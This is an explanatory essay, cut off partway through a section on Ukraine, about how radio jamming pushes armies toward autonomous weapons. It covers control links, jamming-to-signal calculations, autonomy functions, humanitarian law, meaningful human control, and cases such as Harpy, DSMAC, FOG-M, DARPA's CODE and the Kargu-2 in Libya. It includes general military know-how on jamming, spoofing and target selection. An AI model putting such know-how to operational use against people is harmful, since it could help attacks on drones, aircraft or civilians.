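# Electronic warfare as a driver toward autonomous weapons, and the alternatives

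## How a drone is controlled, how jamming cuts it off, and what human control means

Electronic warfare is the military use of radio energy to detect, disrupt or deceive an enemy's electronics, and to protect one's own. Navies were interfering with each other's radios before the First World War. Small attack drones have made it matter to ordinary infantry, because operators some kilometres away steer most of these drones by radio. Jamming breaks the radio connection by transmitting noise strong enough that the receiver cannot pick out the signal.

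An army whose drones keep losing contact can use a connection that survives jamming, such as an optical fibre that unspools behind the drone. It can also install software that does part of the operator's work after contact is lost. If the software lets the drone, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention, the drone is an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, links the expected military value of these weapons to places where communications are poor or blocked. How strongly jamming encourages armies to adopt them depends partly on radio physics and partly on which of the operator's tasks the software takes over.

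### Three signals and their receivers

An attack drone may depend on three radio signals. Two make up the control link, which carries commands from the operator to the drone and video from the drone's camera to the operator's screen or goggles. The third comes from navigation satellites, which broadcast timing signals that a receiver on the drone uses to work out its position.

Few drones need all three. An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot flies using video from its camera, usually into the target. It needs commands and video, but a practised pilot can fly it without satellite navigation. A one-way attack drone, such as the Russian Geran (a version of the Iranian Shahed), is larger and flies tens to thousands of kilometres before exploding on its target. In its basic form, it follows coordinates its crew entered before launch, so it has no control link to jam,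 but it relies on satellite navigation.

Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that nearly all current drone systems need a human for flight control, navigation, the camera and payload, and the final approach to the target. An operator who loses the control link loses all of these at once.

A jammer interferes with receivers, not transmitters. To block a drone's video link, for example, the jamming has to reach the operator's receiver at the ground station, as the textbook excerpted in GlobalSpec's *EW 102* explains. That station may be in a cellar several kilometres behind the front. Commands are easier to block because their receiver is on the drone, which is in the air and flying toward the defender. The drone also carries the satellite navigation receiver, whose signals travel about 20,000 km and arrive so faint that a modest transmitter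 nearby can overpower them.

A jammer can therefore cut one direction of the control link and leave the other working. JED's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, an article in an electronic warfare trade journal, ranks this as the jammer's second-best result, after cutting both. For an FPV pilot, losing one direction is nearly as bad as losing both, because a pilot who can't steer will miss, and one who can steer but has no video usually will too.

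Spoofing sends the same receivers false signals, usually imitation satellite navigation signals, so that they compute a wrong position. Each real satellite broadcasts the time and its own location. The receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive, converts the delays into distances, and uses four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and its clock error. If a spoofer shifts one apparent delay by a millionth of a second, the calculated distance to that satellite shifts by about 300 metres. The drone's software can detect when jamming has left the receiver without a position and switch to another method of navigation, but a successfully spoofed receiver keeps supplying a position, and the autopilot steers by it.

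Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that many jamming and spoofing attacks affect a whole area rather than a particular aircraft. An army that uses them can therefore bring down its own drones and mislead civilian aircraft.

### Distance, height and the jamming ratio

The radio signals that drones use travel in nearly straight lines, so two antennas can connect only while neither the ground nor the curve of the earth stands between them. The radio horizon is the greatest distance at which they can do so over smooth ground. The usual approximation is

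d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

with the distance d in kilometres and the two antenna heights in metres. (Pure geometry gives 3.57 instead of 4.12; the lower atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downward and adds some range.) For an operator's antenna at 2 metres and a drone at 100 metres, the horizon lies about 47 km away. With the drone at 2 metres it shrinks to about 12 km, and real hills, woods and buildings shorten it much further. A drone diving at a vehicle behind a treeline can therefore lose its operator in the last seconds with no jammer anywhere near. The horizon limits jammers too: they also need a clear line to the receiver.

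Inside the horizon, the stronger signal at the receiver tends to win. In free space a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it has travelled. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare*, a set of course slides, applies this to both transmitters and divides one result by the other. The wavelength and the receiver's own antenna cancel out, since both signals arrive at the same place in the same band. If the operator and the jammer also have equal antennas, what remains is

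J/S = (P_J / P_T) × (R_T / R_J)²

J/S is the ratio of jamming power to signal power at the drone's receiver. P_J is the jammer's power and P_T is the operator's. R_T is the distance from the operator to the drone, and R_J is the distance from the jammer to the drone. (The Academy inverts the ratio, writing it as signal over jamming.) Doubling the jammer's power doubles J/S, and halving the jammer's distance to the drone quadruples it.

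A link can keep working after J/S passes 1. In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver switch frequencies together in a prearranged sequence, so a jammer on any one frequency interferes only briefly. In spread spectrum, the transmitter uses a code to spread the message over a wide band. The receiver applies the same code, which reassembles the message and spreads the jamming thinly. In the Academy's practice problem, a radio-guided missile's receiver still works when the jamming is more than sixteen times as strong as the signal.

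Now take an operator 10 km from a target, transmitting with 1 watt. A 10-watt jammer stands at the target, the antennas are equal, and the link tolerates a ratio of 100. This is an idealised illustration, in round numbers that describe no particular system. When the drone is x km from the target, it is also x km from the jammer and 10 − x km from the operator. The link fails when

10 × ((10 − x) / x)² = 100

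which means that (10 − x)/x equals the square root of 10, about 3.16, and x is about 2.4 km. At 25 metres per second the drone still has 96 seconds to fly.

| Drone's distance from target | Jamming ratio at the drone | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|
| 8 km | 0.6 | 320 s |
| 5 km | 10 | 200 s |
| 2.4 km | 100 (link fails) | 96 s |
| 1 km | 810 | 40 s |
| 0.5 km | 3,610 | 20 s |

For most of the flight, the jammer has no effect. The jamming-to-signal ratio then climbs steeply because the drone is moving away from its operator and toward the jammer. Raising the operator's transmitter power from 1 watt to 10 preserves the link only until the drone is 0.9 km from the target, 36 seconds before impact. In this model, no finite power can preserve the link until impact, because the ratio grows without limit as the drone nears the jammer.

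A shorter link does help. A transmitter that comes close enough to the receiver "burns through" the jamming, as electronic warfare officers put it. In JED's example, when a jammer is 4 km from the receiver, the transmitter must come within about 2.5 km for its signal to match the jamming. Moving the jammer 1 km closer cuts that distance to 1.9 km. JED uses a different rule for signal loss because signals near the ground weaken with roughly the fourth power of distance. Under that rule, the drone above would lose contact earlier, at 3.6 km, with 144 seconds to go. A drone flying high is closer to free-space conditions, and a jammer off to the side of the target would also change the figures.

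The video receiver is with the operator, so it stays 10 km from the jammer throughout the flight. If the drone also transmits with 1 watt, the ratio at that receiver never exceeds 10, even at impact. A video link carries far more data than a command link and usually tolerates less interference, so either may fail first, depending on the equipment. If the video link is robust enough, the operator could watch the entire final approach without being able to change it.

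A jammer that protects a target therefore tends to break contact close to that target, where the camera first shows enough detail for a person to tell a military truck from a civilian one, or to notice people standing beside it. Human judgement matters most in this part of the flight. For armies in Ukraine, where jammers spread along the front after 2022, the practical problem was the minute and a half without contact.

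### Four functions that "autonomy" may cover

Calling a drone "autonomous" often leaves unclear what it does by itself. Lundgren and Wood argue that autonomy belongs to particular functions of a weapon and that people should specify which ones. They use the US military's breakdown of an attack into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. Four functions matter for drones under jamming.

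Autonomous navigation means getting to a place without a pilot and, if necessary, without satellites; it does not include choosing what to attack. Inertial sensors measure the drone's acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds up these measurements to estimate its position. Small errors also add up, so the estimate drifts. The software can correct it by comparing the camera's view of the ground with a stored map, or by building a map during the flight.

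Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last stretch to a target a human has already chosen. The operator marks an object in the camera image, and lock is the moment the software begins tracking that object as the target. From then on, the software finds the object in each new frame and steers to keep it in the right place in the picture. A simple tracker follows a pattern of pixels without identifying it as a tank or a tractor. In the worked example, a lock before the 2.4 km mark would let the attack continue through the jamming, if the camera could make out the target from there.

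For target recognition, developers train a model on many labelled images until it can mark out objects in a new image and give each a category and a confidence score. The result may be only a box on the operator's screen. Corbett's article for the Modern War Institute describes how a scouting drone that loses its link could fly on to areas its unit chose beforehand and scan them for the types of equipment on a list. When it finds a match, it estimates the coordinates, then flies back toward the place where it lost contact until it can report. This drone navigates and recognises targets on its own, but people still decide whether to fire.

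With onboard target selection, software on the weapon, rather than a human, decides which particular object to attack. This can be a small technical addition. Recognition software identifies candidate targets and terminal guidance carries out the attack, so the only new part may be a rule connecting them, such as one to attack the first object that matches a category with enough confidence. Outside observers may find it hard to tell from the hardware whether a drone has such a rule.

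Letting a machine find its own targets is a significant moral change. Lundgren and Wood consider it "much less fraught" for a machine to track a target that a human has identified from their own knowledge of the situation than to find one itself. A person who picks the target has looked at that particular object and judged it, whereas a person who lets the machine find one has judged only a category of target.

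### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe the human role by its place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is activated.

Jamming can change which of these categories a weapon falls into, because a human needs a link to supervise a weapon as well as to steer it. If a weapon with a human on the loop loses contact, the human is out of the loop, unless its designers have made it break off the attack. The terms also don't specify which decision the human makes. A pilot who locks a drone onto a vehicle and then loses the signal was in the loop when choosing the target but is out of it for the rest of the flight.

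Definitions of an autonomous weapon are based mainly on whether the weapon selects its own targets. The US Department of Defense, quoted by Lundgren and Wood, defines such a weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention." The department expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch use similar definitions.

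Governments have been working on a common wording in a UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems in Geneva. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), they provisionally agreed to characterise such a system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. They added that a weapon can still fit this description if a person set the parameters of the target. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations (2026) preparatory committee. During the last negotiations, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed for. On that reading, it would cover a drone with a working target-selection mode even if its unit normally flies it by hand. The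 chair also said that a weapon remains within the characterisation if it chooses its own target from a class of targets, and distinguished this from a case where the people planning the attack have themselves identified a particular formation.

Lundgren and Wood object that the common definition is so broad that it covers missile-defence systems, radar-homing missiles and even landmines, all of which have existed for decades. Narrower definitions exclude too much. The British defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it had no autonomous weapons and planned none. The broad definition is more useful for studying the effects of jamming, because it focuses on the one decision that may pass from the operator to the software. Whether a drone under terminal guidance counts as autonomous is a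 harder legal question, which national rules and the treaty talks address more directly.

### What the law of war asks of the attacker

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, imposes three duties on attackers in every attack. Distinction requires them to aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians. They must do what they can to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce the harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. The main treaty text is the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which not every military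 power has joined.

The duty to verify is hardest to meet when a weapon selects its own targets. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, explains why in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Verification concerns the specific object under attack. A commander may be sure that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets and still not know whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van. The attackers can complete the verification before launch if a human has already picked out the object, but not if the weapon will pick it later, because there is no particular object to verify yet.

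The ICRC holds that people must make all the legal judgements before activation, and it wants strict limits on target types, area and duration so that they can realistically do so. Sari replies that this leaves part of the duty unfulfilled, and sees three ways to fulfil it after launch. The weapon can return control to an operator and send its sensor data. The machine can make the assessments itself, though most experts think current systems cannot assess proportionality, which requires value judgements. Or designers can make the weapon break off any attack that would raise questions it cannot handle, though this would limit its military usefulness.

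Sari objects that handing control back slows the attack. Jamming adds a more basic problem, because the handover needs the link that has failed. A jammed weapon that selects its own targets is left with the other two options. Jamming can also cause problems when a human has chosen the target. The operator may have verified it properly but, with the link gone, be unable to cancel the attack when an ambulance pulls up beside the target.

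### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a British debate in 2013. A minister had assured the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control", but a 2011 paper on military doctrine had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and added that this could be entirely legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, drew attention to the gap between the minister's assurance and the doctrine. Nobody envisaged a weapon for which no human set any parameters, so a promise of human control excluded almost nothing. The group called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and set out three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been proposed as a target, and the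 likely effects of the attack. A human must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Richard Moyes developed the idea in a background paper for Article 36 (2016), starting from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not really exercise control. The second premise matters for jammed drones because a video link can be good enough for an operator to press the button but too poor for them to judge what is on the screen. Moyes named the elements that later writers usually repeat: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the aim, the weapon and its surroundings;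 timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention; and a framework of accountability.

When the link is lost, the operator can no longer intervene and no new information arrives. In Moyes's account, this matters more when the weapon operates alone over a larger area or for longer, because in equally complex surroundings it is then less predictable and so less under control. By this measure, a drone that flies its last 96 seconds toward a vehicle its pilot has already examined is under far more human control than one that searches a district for an hour, even if the same jammer cut off both.

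Some people find the phrase "meaningful human control" too vague to be helpful. The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, note that states and organisations have read "meaningful" to require anything from direct human oversight to control through programming. Moyes had expected this complaint and argued that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until governments spelled out what they required.

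The 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its measures include limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks a system may make by itself, all of which a commander can set before launch. It also asked states to ensure that such weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The "or" is important because an onboard timer can still stop a weapon when jamming blocks the order to stop.

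## Before 2022: missiles and drones built to work without a link

Armies and navies had weapons that worked without a radio link decades before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. American weapons have had autonomous functions for more than eight decades, according to the US government's commission on artificial intelligence, NSCAI. Other weapons kept a person connected through a wire, and later through an optical fibre. Designers often built these weapons to solve problems other than jamming, so the fact that the weapons exist doesn't show that jamming leads to autonomy.

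### Homing on the enemy's transmitter

A radar has to transmit to detect anything, and its signal reveals its position. An anti-radiation missile uses a receiver to find the direction of the signal and steers toward it, so it needs no operator after launch. Jamming is a poor defence because a jammer also transmits, and some missiles can home on it. American aircraft fired an early type, the Shrike, at North Vietnamese radars in the 1960s. Crews learned to switch off their radars when they suspected a launch, which left the missile with no signal to follow.

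In the 1980s Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy, a weapon that could wait for a radar that had been switched off to come back on. It is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack. James Vincent of The Verge describes it in an article that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook. A crew launches the Harpy from the ground, and it can stay over the target area for up to nine hours, scanning for emissions from air-defence radars and diving onto any radar it detects. An air-defence crew may save its radar by keeping it off for those nine hours, but can't use it for defence during that time.

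IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the Harpy "fully autonomous", and IAI advertises that a crew can launch it without knowing where the target is. The crew chooses the area and the kind of signal, and the weapon selects the particular radar. Armies had this kind of onboard target selection long before anyone could run image recognition on a small drone. It was not a secret, either. Israel sold Harpys to China in 1995, according to DIMSE's *The Harpy*.

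The Harpy can do this because its targets emit radar signals that identify them. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on autonomous weapons, told Vincent that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in their backpack, whereas software that recognises people in images might mistake the child for a soldier. But the Harpy cannot tell from a radar signal who is standing beside the antenna, so the launch crew has to judge the danger to civilians in advance.

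Many later loitering munitions gave the operator a larger role. According to *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability*, operators reportedly approve each strike, watch through a two-way data link and can call off an attack, although the study also describes a general trend toward more autonomy in targeting. Janes reported in *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* that IAI had added a camera and a human operator to a smaller radar-homing model. IAI therefore built a link into this successor even though its earlier weapon already worked autonomously. The camera lets the operator attack targets that do not transmit and call off an attack.

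Drone pilots also transmit radio signals. In 2025 the Turkish company STM announced that its Kargu drone, fitted with a radio seeker, had located an FPV pilot in field tests by detecting signals from the pilot's antennas. An operator then controlled the dive.

### Navigation by photograph

The Tomahawk cruise missile navigates mainly by inertial sensors, whose errors grow during flight. *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching*, by Irani and Christ, explains how the missile corrects these errors with the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC), which American engineers designed in the late 1970s.

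Before launch, planners choose a scene along the route from reconnaissance photographs. They lower the resolution and reduce every pixel to one of two values, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than its surroundings. As the missile passes over the scene, its camera photographs the ground, using a strobe light at night, and the onboard computer processes each frame in the same way. The computer lays the frame over the stored image at every position and counts the pixels that match. The position with the most matching pixels should show where the missile is.

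At a wrong position, about half the pixels agree by chance. If a frame has n independent pixels and the computer adds up the results from k frames, the typical random variation around one half is

s = 1 / (2 × √(n × k))

In an idealised frame of 400 pixels, s is 2.5 percentage points. If haze and changed shadows reduce agreement at the true position to 55%, that is only two standard deviations above chance, and about twenty in a thousand wrong positions would score higher. Adding nine frames together reduces s to about 0.8 points, so the true position is six standard deviations above chance. The first widely used version of DSMAC found the best position for each of three frames separately and accepted a result only if at least two fitted the missile's known motion. Irani and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory invented the later version, which shifts the results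 to allow for that motion and then sums them, so it can find the true position even when no single frame reveals it.

Reconnaissance photographs may be weeks or months old by the time the missile flies, and foliage and shadows change, so planners have to predict when each scene will still be recognisable. Their predictions were good enough for the US Navy to use DSMAC against Iraq in 1991.

Carr and Sobek (1980), in *Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC)*, called this "autonomous missile guidance", by which they meant navigation, since people had already chosen the target and the route. The main reason for the design was inertial drift, not jamming, and satellite navigation was still years from completion. But a missile that navigates by looking at the ground is also immune to false satellite signals, which became valuable later. The equipment has changed most. *Автономна далекобійна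 зброя РФ* (Russia's autonomous long-range weapons; Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, November 2026) describes the counterpart on Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile as a unit of about 20 kg with a 25-megahertz processor. A computer the size of a credit card can now do similar work.

### Wires, then optical fibre

From the 1950s, armies also used anti-tank missiles that trailed thin wires back to the launcher. One was the American TOW, whose name We Are The Mighty's *EFOGM* expands as tube-launched, optically tracked and wire-guided. The gunner keeps a sight on the tank while the launcher measures how far the missile has strayed from the line of sight and sends corrections through the wires. A radio jammer can't interfere because the missile has no radio receiver. However, the gunner must keep the tank in view for the whole flight and may be visible to its crew.

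Torpedo designers turned to wire because radio barely penetrates seawater. A submarine's crew can steer the torpedo over the wire, using the submarine's larger sonar, until the torpedo's own sonar picks up the target. If the wire breaks, many torpedoes can continue the search alone. Navies thus combined a protected link with onboard homing well before drone makers faced the same choice.

Optical fibre made it possible to send video back as well. Biswas, Bowen and colleagues (1986) describe a guidance link that the US Army had developed with two companies for the Fiber-Optic Guided Missile, or FOG-M. The Army based the missile on TOW and put a television camera in its nose (Army Technology, *EFOGM anti-armour missile system*). According to *The Fiberoptic Guided Missile (FOG-M)* (Jacobs, 1989), the gunner sat in a vehicle hidden behind terrain, picked a target on the video from the missile,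 and either locked an automatic tracker onto it or steered by hand to impact. Jacobs gives special attention to how the fibre was wound, since it had to unspool behind the missile without breaking.

FOG-M combined automation with an intact link. With the tracker engaged, the missile had terminal guidance, and the gunner could still see what the tracker was following. The system could also navigate by matching images, much as DSMAC did.

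The Army cancelled its main fibre-optic missile programme in January 1991, according to Military Periscope's *Fiber-Optic Guided Missile (FOG-M)*. In 1994 it gave Raytheon a $40 million contract for an enhanced version, as Think Defence records. This version flew itself toward a chosen area while the gunner turned its camera to inspect possible targets. The missile was meant to find targets behind hills and foliage or in towns, according to FAS's *Enhanced Fiber Optic Guided Missile (EFOGM)*. Ground blocks radio as effectively as a jammer does, so fibre solved both problems. The Army never bought the missile in quantity, and fibre became common only when small, cheap drones began carrying it in Ukraine.

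### CODE and drones in denied areas

By the 2010s the United States relied on large drones that each needed at least one operator and a working radio connection. DARPA (2015), the Pentagon's research agency, argued that these requirements made drones expensive to use in large numbers and hard to use against moving targets where an enemy contested the radio spectrum. It began a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) to develop software that would let existing aircraft tolerate low-bandwidth or broken connections. One person would command a team of drones as it searched for, identified and engaged targets (DARPA, 2016).

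The most relevant test took place over three weeks in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that a human commander gave objectives to up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. The testers then cut off communications and satellite navigation for extended periods. The drones divided the work among themselves and continued "without live human direction", engaging planned targets and "pop-up" targets that appeared during the mission. A simulated air-defence network protected the targets.

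According to DARPA (2019), drones that lost contact had previously reverted to their last programmed mission, whereas drones running DARPA's CODE software could change the plan together. In the final demonstration, six small Tigershark drones flew with up to 14 virtual aircraft, and the US Navy then took over the software. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for, and the threats and targets were virtual. The tests therefore showed that the software could coordinate aircraft without a link, but they did not show that it could tell real targets from civilian objects.

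DARPA's descriptions also left open the key question of who would decide whether to attack a new target that appeared after the link failed. The drones were meant to engage targets under set rules and "under the supervision of a single human mission commander" (Hoffman, 2018, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) Phase 2 Flight Tests*). If a new target appeared without a link, either the commander had already approved that type of target, or the drones waited, or the software decided. DARPA did not specify which in its announcement of the Arizona test.

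### The argument that jamming would force autonomy

Before CODE had flown these tests, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, set out the military reasoning in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He wrote that human supervision needs reliable communications and that adversaries will try to jam them, which "may drive militaries to consider fully autonomous weapons". A drone that has lost contact with its operator can't get permission to attack a missile launcher it has just found. If it waits or returns to base, the launcher may have moved by the time anyone sends another drone, so a military that expects jamming has a reason to let the drone decide whether to attack.

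Scharre doubted that this reason was strong enough. Losing contact leaves designers with several options, which he sorted by what the drone may do next:

| Rule after contact is lost | Attack targets a human has authorised | Use lethal force in self-defence | Attack newly found targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | No |
| Fail-dangerous | Yes | Yes, limited | No |
| Fail-deadly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

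Only the last rule permits autonomous attacks on new targets. Homing missiles count as "fail-safe" here because a person has chosen their targets, and so would a drone that uses terminal guidance to finish an attack its pilot began. An even stricter rule may apply to Israel's Trophy, a defensive system that protects vehicles by intercepting incoming rockets, too quickly for a person to approve each shot. On an unmanned vehicle, Trophy reportedly shuts down if it loses contact with the remote operator, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Since 2012, the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 had also barred semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets after losing contact.

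Scharre also pointed out that communications under jamming are not "all-or-nothing". Capable militaries can use jam-resistant radios, which have less range and capacity, and put the controller in a vehicle not far behind the drones. The shorter link also lowers the ratio of jamming to signal. The drones handle routine tasks and refer only the decision to attack to a person.

Scharre worried more about software failure. A person who approves each attack can stop after the first mistake, while a faulty autonomous weapon could repeat it until it runs out of ammunition, and so could every other weapon with the same fault. He illustrates the value of a late human decision with an incident from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, an American crew was steering a missile by its camera toward a suspected radar in Serbia. The picture became clearer 12 seconds before impact, and the crew saw what looked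 like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer diverted the missile into an empty field, which would have been impossible if jamming had cut the link before the picture cleared.

These objections were sound for the forces Scharre had in mind, which had expensive aircraft and crewed vehicles nearby. They are weaker for infantry using cheap drones, because infantry can't easily move a controller forward under fire. Authorising targets in advance also works better for a bridge than for a truck that will have left by the time the drone arrives. Scharre also thought the balance between radios and jammers could favour the human controller, but others were less sure. Weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, Michael O'Hanlon wrote for Brookings (2022) that faster frequency hopping, laser links and switching between networks would make communications harder to disrupt, but that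 the disruptions would become "much more threatening".

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

By 2022, many newspapers had reported that an autonomous drone had hunted people. Their source was a 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo. The report describes how forces of the UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, drove back troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish rotor drone that dives into its target. According to the panel, users had programmed these weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

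The panel described how users had programmed the weapons, but did not establish that any attack took place without a connection, or that such an attack killed anyone. It also listed the weapons with an "or", which leaves open which of them hit the convoys. Vincent's article added to the confusion by quoting the panel as writing that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties", when the phrase referred to their Pantsir air-defence systems.

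Specialists disagreed about how much to infer from the report. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 had used machine learning to select targets, but he also said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether it had attacked people autonomously. Jack McDonald of King's College London told Vincent that the drone could be used that way, but that there was no proof it had been, and that it was hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon when rockets and howitzers were firing in the same battle. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, concluded that it was "impossible to say" whether the strike had crossed a threshold, because the drone was closer to a heat-seeking missile if its software had only locked onto and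 tracked targets.

STM, which makes the Kargu-2, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously. The EurAsian Times reported its chief executive as saying that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel until the end. The company's advertising had been less clear. *Slippery Slope* (2021), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes a claim that the drone could "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of target coordinates". Flying to coordinates that a person has entered is autonomous navigation. The word "find", which would mean that the drone also selects its target, came from the panel. Inspecting the wreckage might not show whether a Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously, since the drone looks the same in either mode.

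The episode is even weaker as evidence that jamming causes autonomy. The panel reported heavy jamming in the same offensive, but it came from the Kargu-2's own side, where a Turkish system, the Koral, had neutralised Haftar's drones. A force's jamming can also cut the links to its own drones, which would be a reason to program them to work without one. But the panel did not give that reason, and in its account of the offensive it did not report that Haftar's forces jammed the Kargu-2.

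## 2022 to 2024: jamming spreads along the front in Ukraine

### From a few large jammers to many small ones

Russian jamming was dense in parts of Ukraine within months of the invasion in February 2022. Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, wrote in The Spectator that Ukraine lost 90% of the drones it flew before July, "mainly to electronic warfare". The average quadcopter lasted three flights and the average fixed-wing drone six. Losses varied along the front. Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works* summarises the account of Ihor Shutyi, who commands a Ukrainian brigade's electronic warfare company. Shutyi met almost no jamming near Donetsk in late 2022, and one Mavic, a Chinese quadcopter sold to civilians, survived six months of scouting and dropping munitions. In January 2023 the unit moved south to Huliaipole and lost three Mavics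 in two weeks. Near Bakhmut, it often lost drones on their first flight.

*Meatgrinder* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023) reports that by spring 2023 Russia had moved from a very high density of jammers in the Donbas to a more even spread, with about one major system per 10 km of front, usually some 7 km behind the line. That makes about 120 major systems on a front of roughly 1,200 km. Russia was also giving small jammers to units at every level, and Ukrainian forces estimated that each platoon of Russian line infantry had at least one counter-drone device.

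FPV drones, which both armies bought in larger numbers than any other kind, were poorly equipped to resist jamming. They began as racing toys, and workshops built them from consumer parts. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. The team's drones used unencrypted analogue radio on a handful of frequencies, which as many as a dozen teams might share, so a team sometimes waited half an hour for a free one. A jammer that covered those frequencies could stop nearly every drone in the area. In European Security & Defence's *Beyond the drone line* (2025), a drone supplier said that Russian forces had quickly jammed its drones when their radios were built to NATO standards, and that later models that deliberately departed from those standards held up much better.

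Ukrainian infantry took longer to want jammers. When Shutyi's brigade received its first devices around September 2023, infantry commanders "saw no use for them" and passed them to reconnaissance platoons. In December, Russian FPV drones hit one position 11 times in a day, and commanders began signing requests for jammers without reading the forms. Reuters' *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* reports that soldiers once reserved jammers for their most valuable equipment but commonly had them in trenches and on ordinary vehicles by late 2024. A small jammer is enough for a vehicle because the jamming ratio rises steeply as the drone approaches. In early 2024, Ukrainian drivers told Shutyi that attacking drones were dropping to the ground in front of their pickups.

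Watling and Reynolds found that Russian crews made little effort to coordinate their jamming with other units and attacked whatever Ukrainian signals they could. On the Ukrainian side, Jajcay's team sometimes stayed grounded for hours while its own army's jammers were on. Infantry who heard a drone often switched on a portable jammer without waiting to learn whose drone it was.

### Shells, bombs and rockets

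The best-documented effects of jamming concern weapons that steer by satellite rather than under an operator's control. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments of American munitions, which found that the share of Excalibur artillery shells hitting their targets fell from more than half in early 2023 to less than 10% several months later. The assessors relied on direct visual observation and blamed satellite jamming. They cautioned that the true rate was unclear because crews had fired far fewer shells in the later months and many impacts went unobserved. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress of a steeper fall, from 70% to 6%, according to a news report copied into *Ukraine War Thread Part 2*, a discussion on a pilots' forum.

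Air-dropped JDAM bombs arrived in Ukraine in February 2023, and within weeks some were missing by 20 metres to 1.2 km. The United States and the manufacturers supplied a more resistant version in May, but Russian forces strengthened their countermeasures, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. The hit rate was still above 60% for much of the year. The GBU-39, a small bomb, hit its target nearly 90% of the time. The assessors credited its small surface, which makes it harder to detect and intercept, so its success may have owed as much to evading air defences as to resisting jamming.

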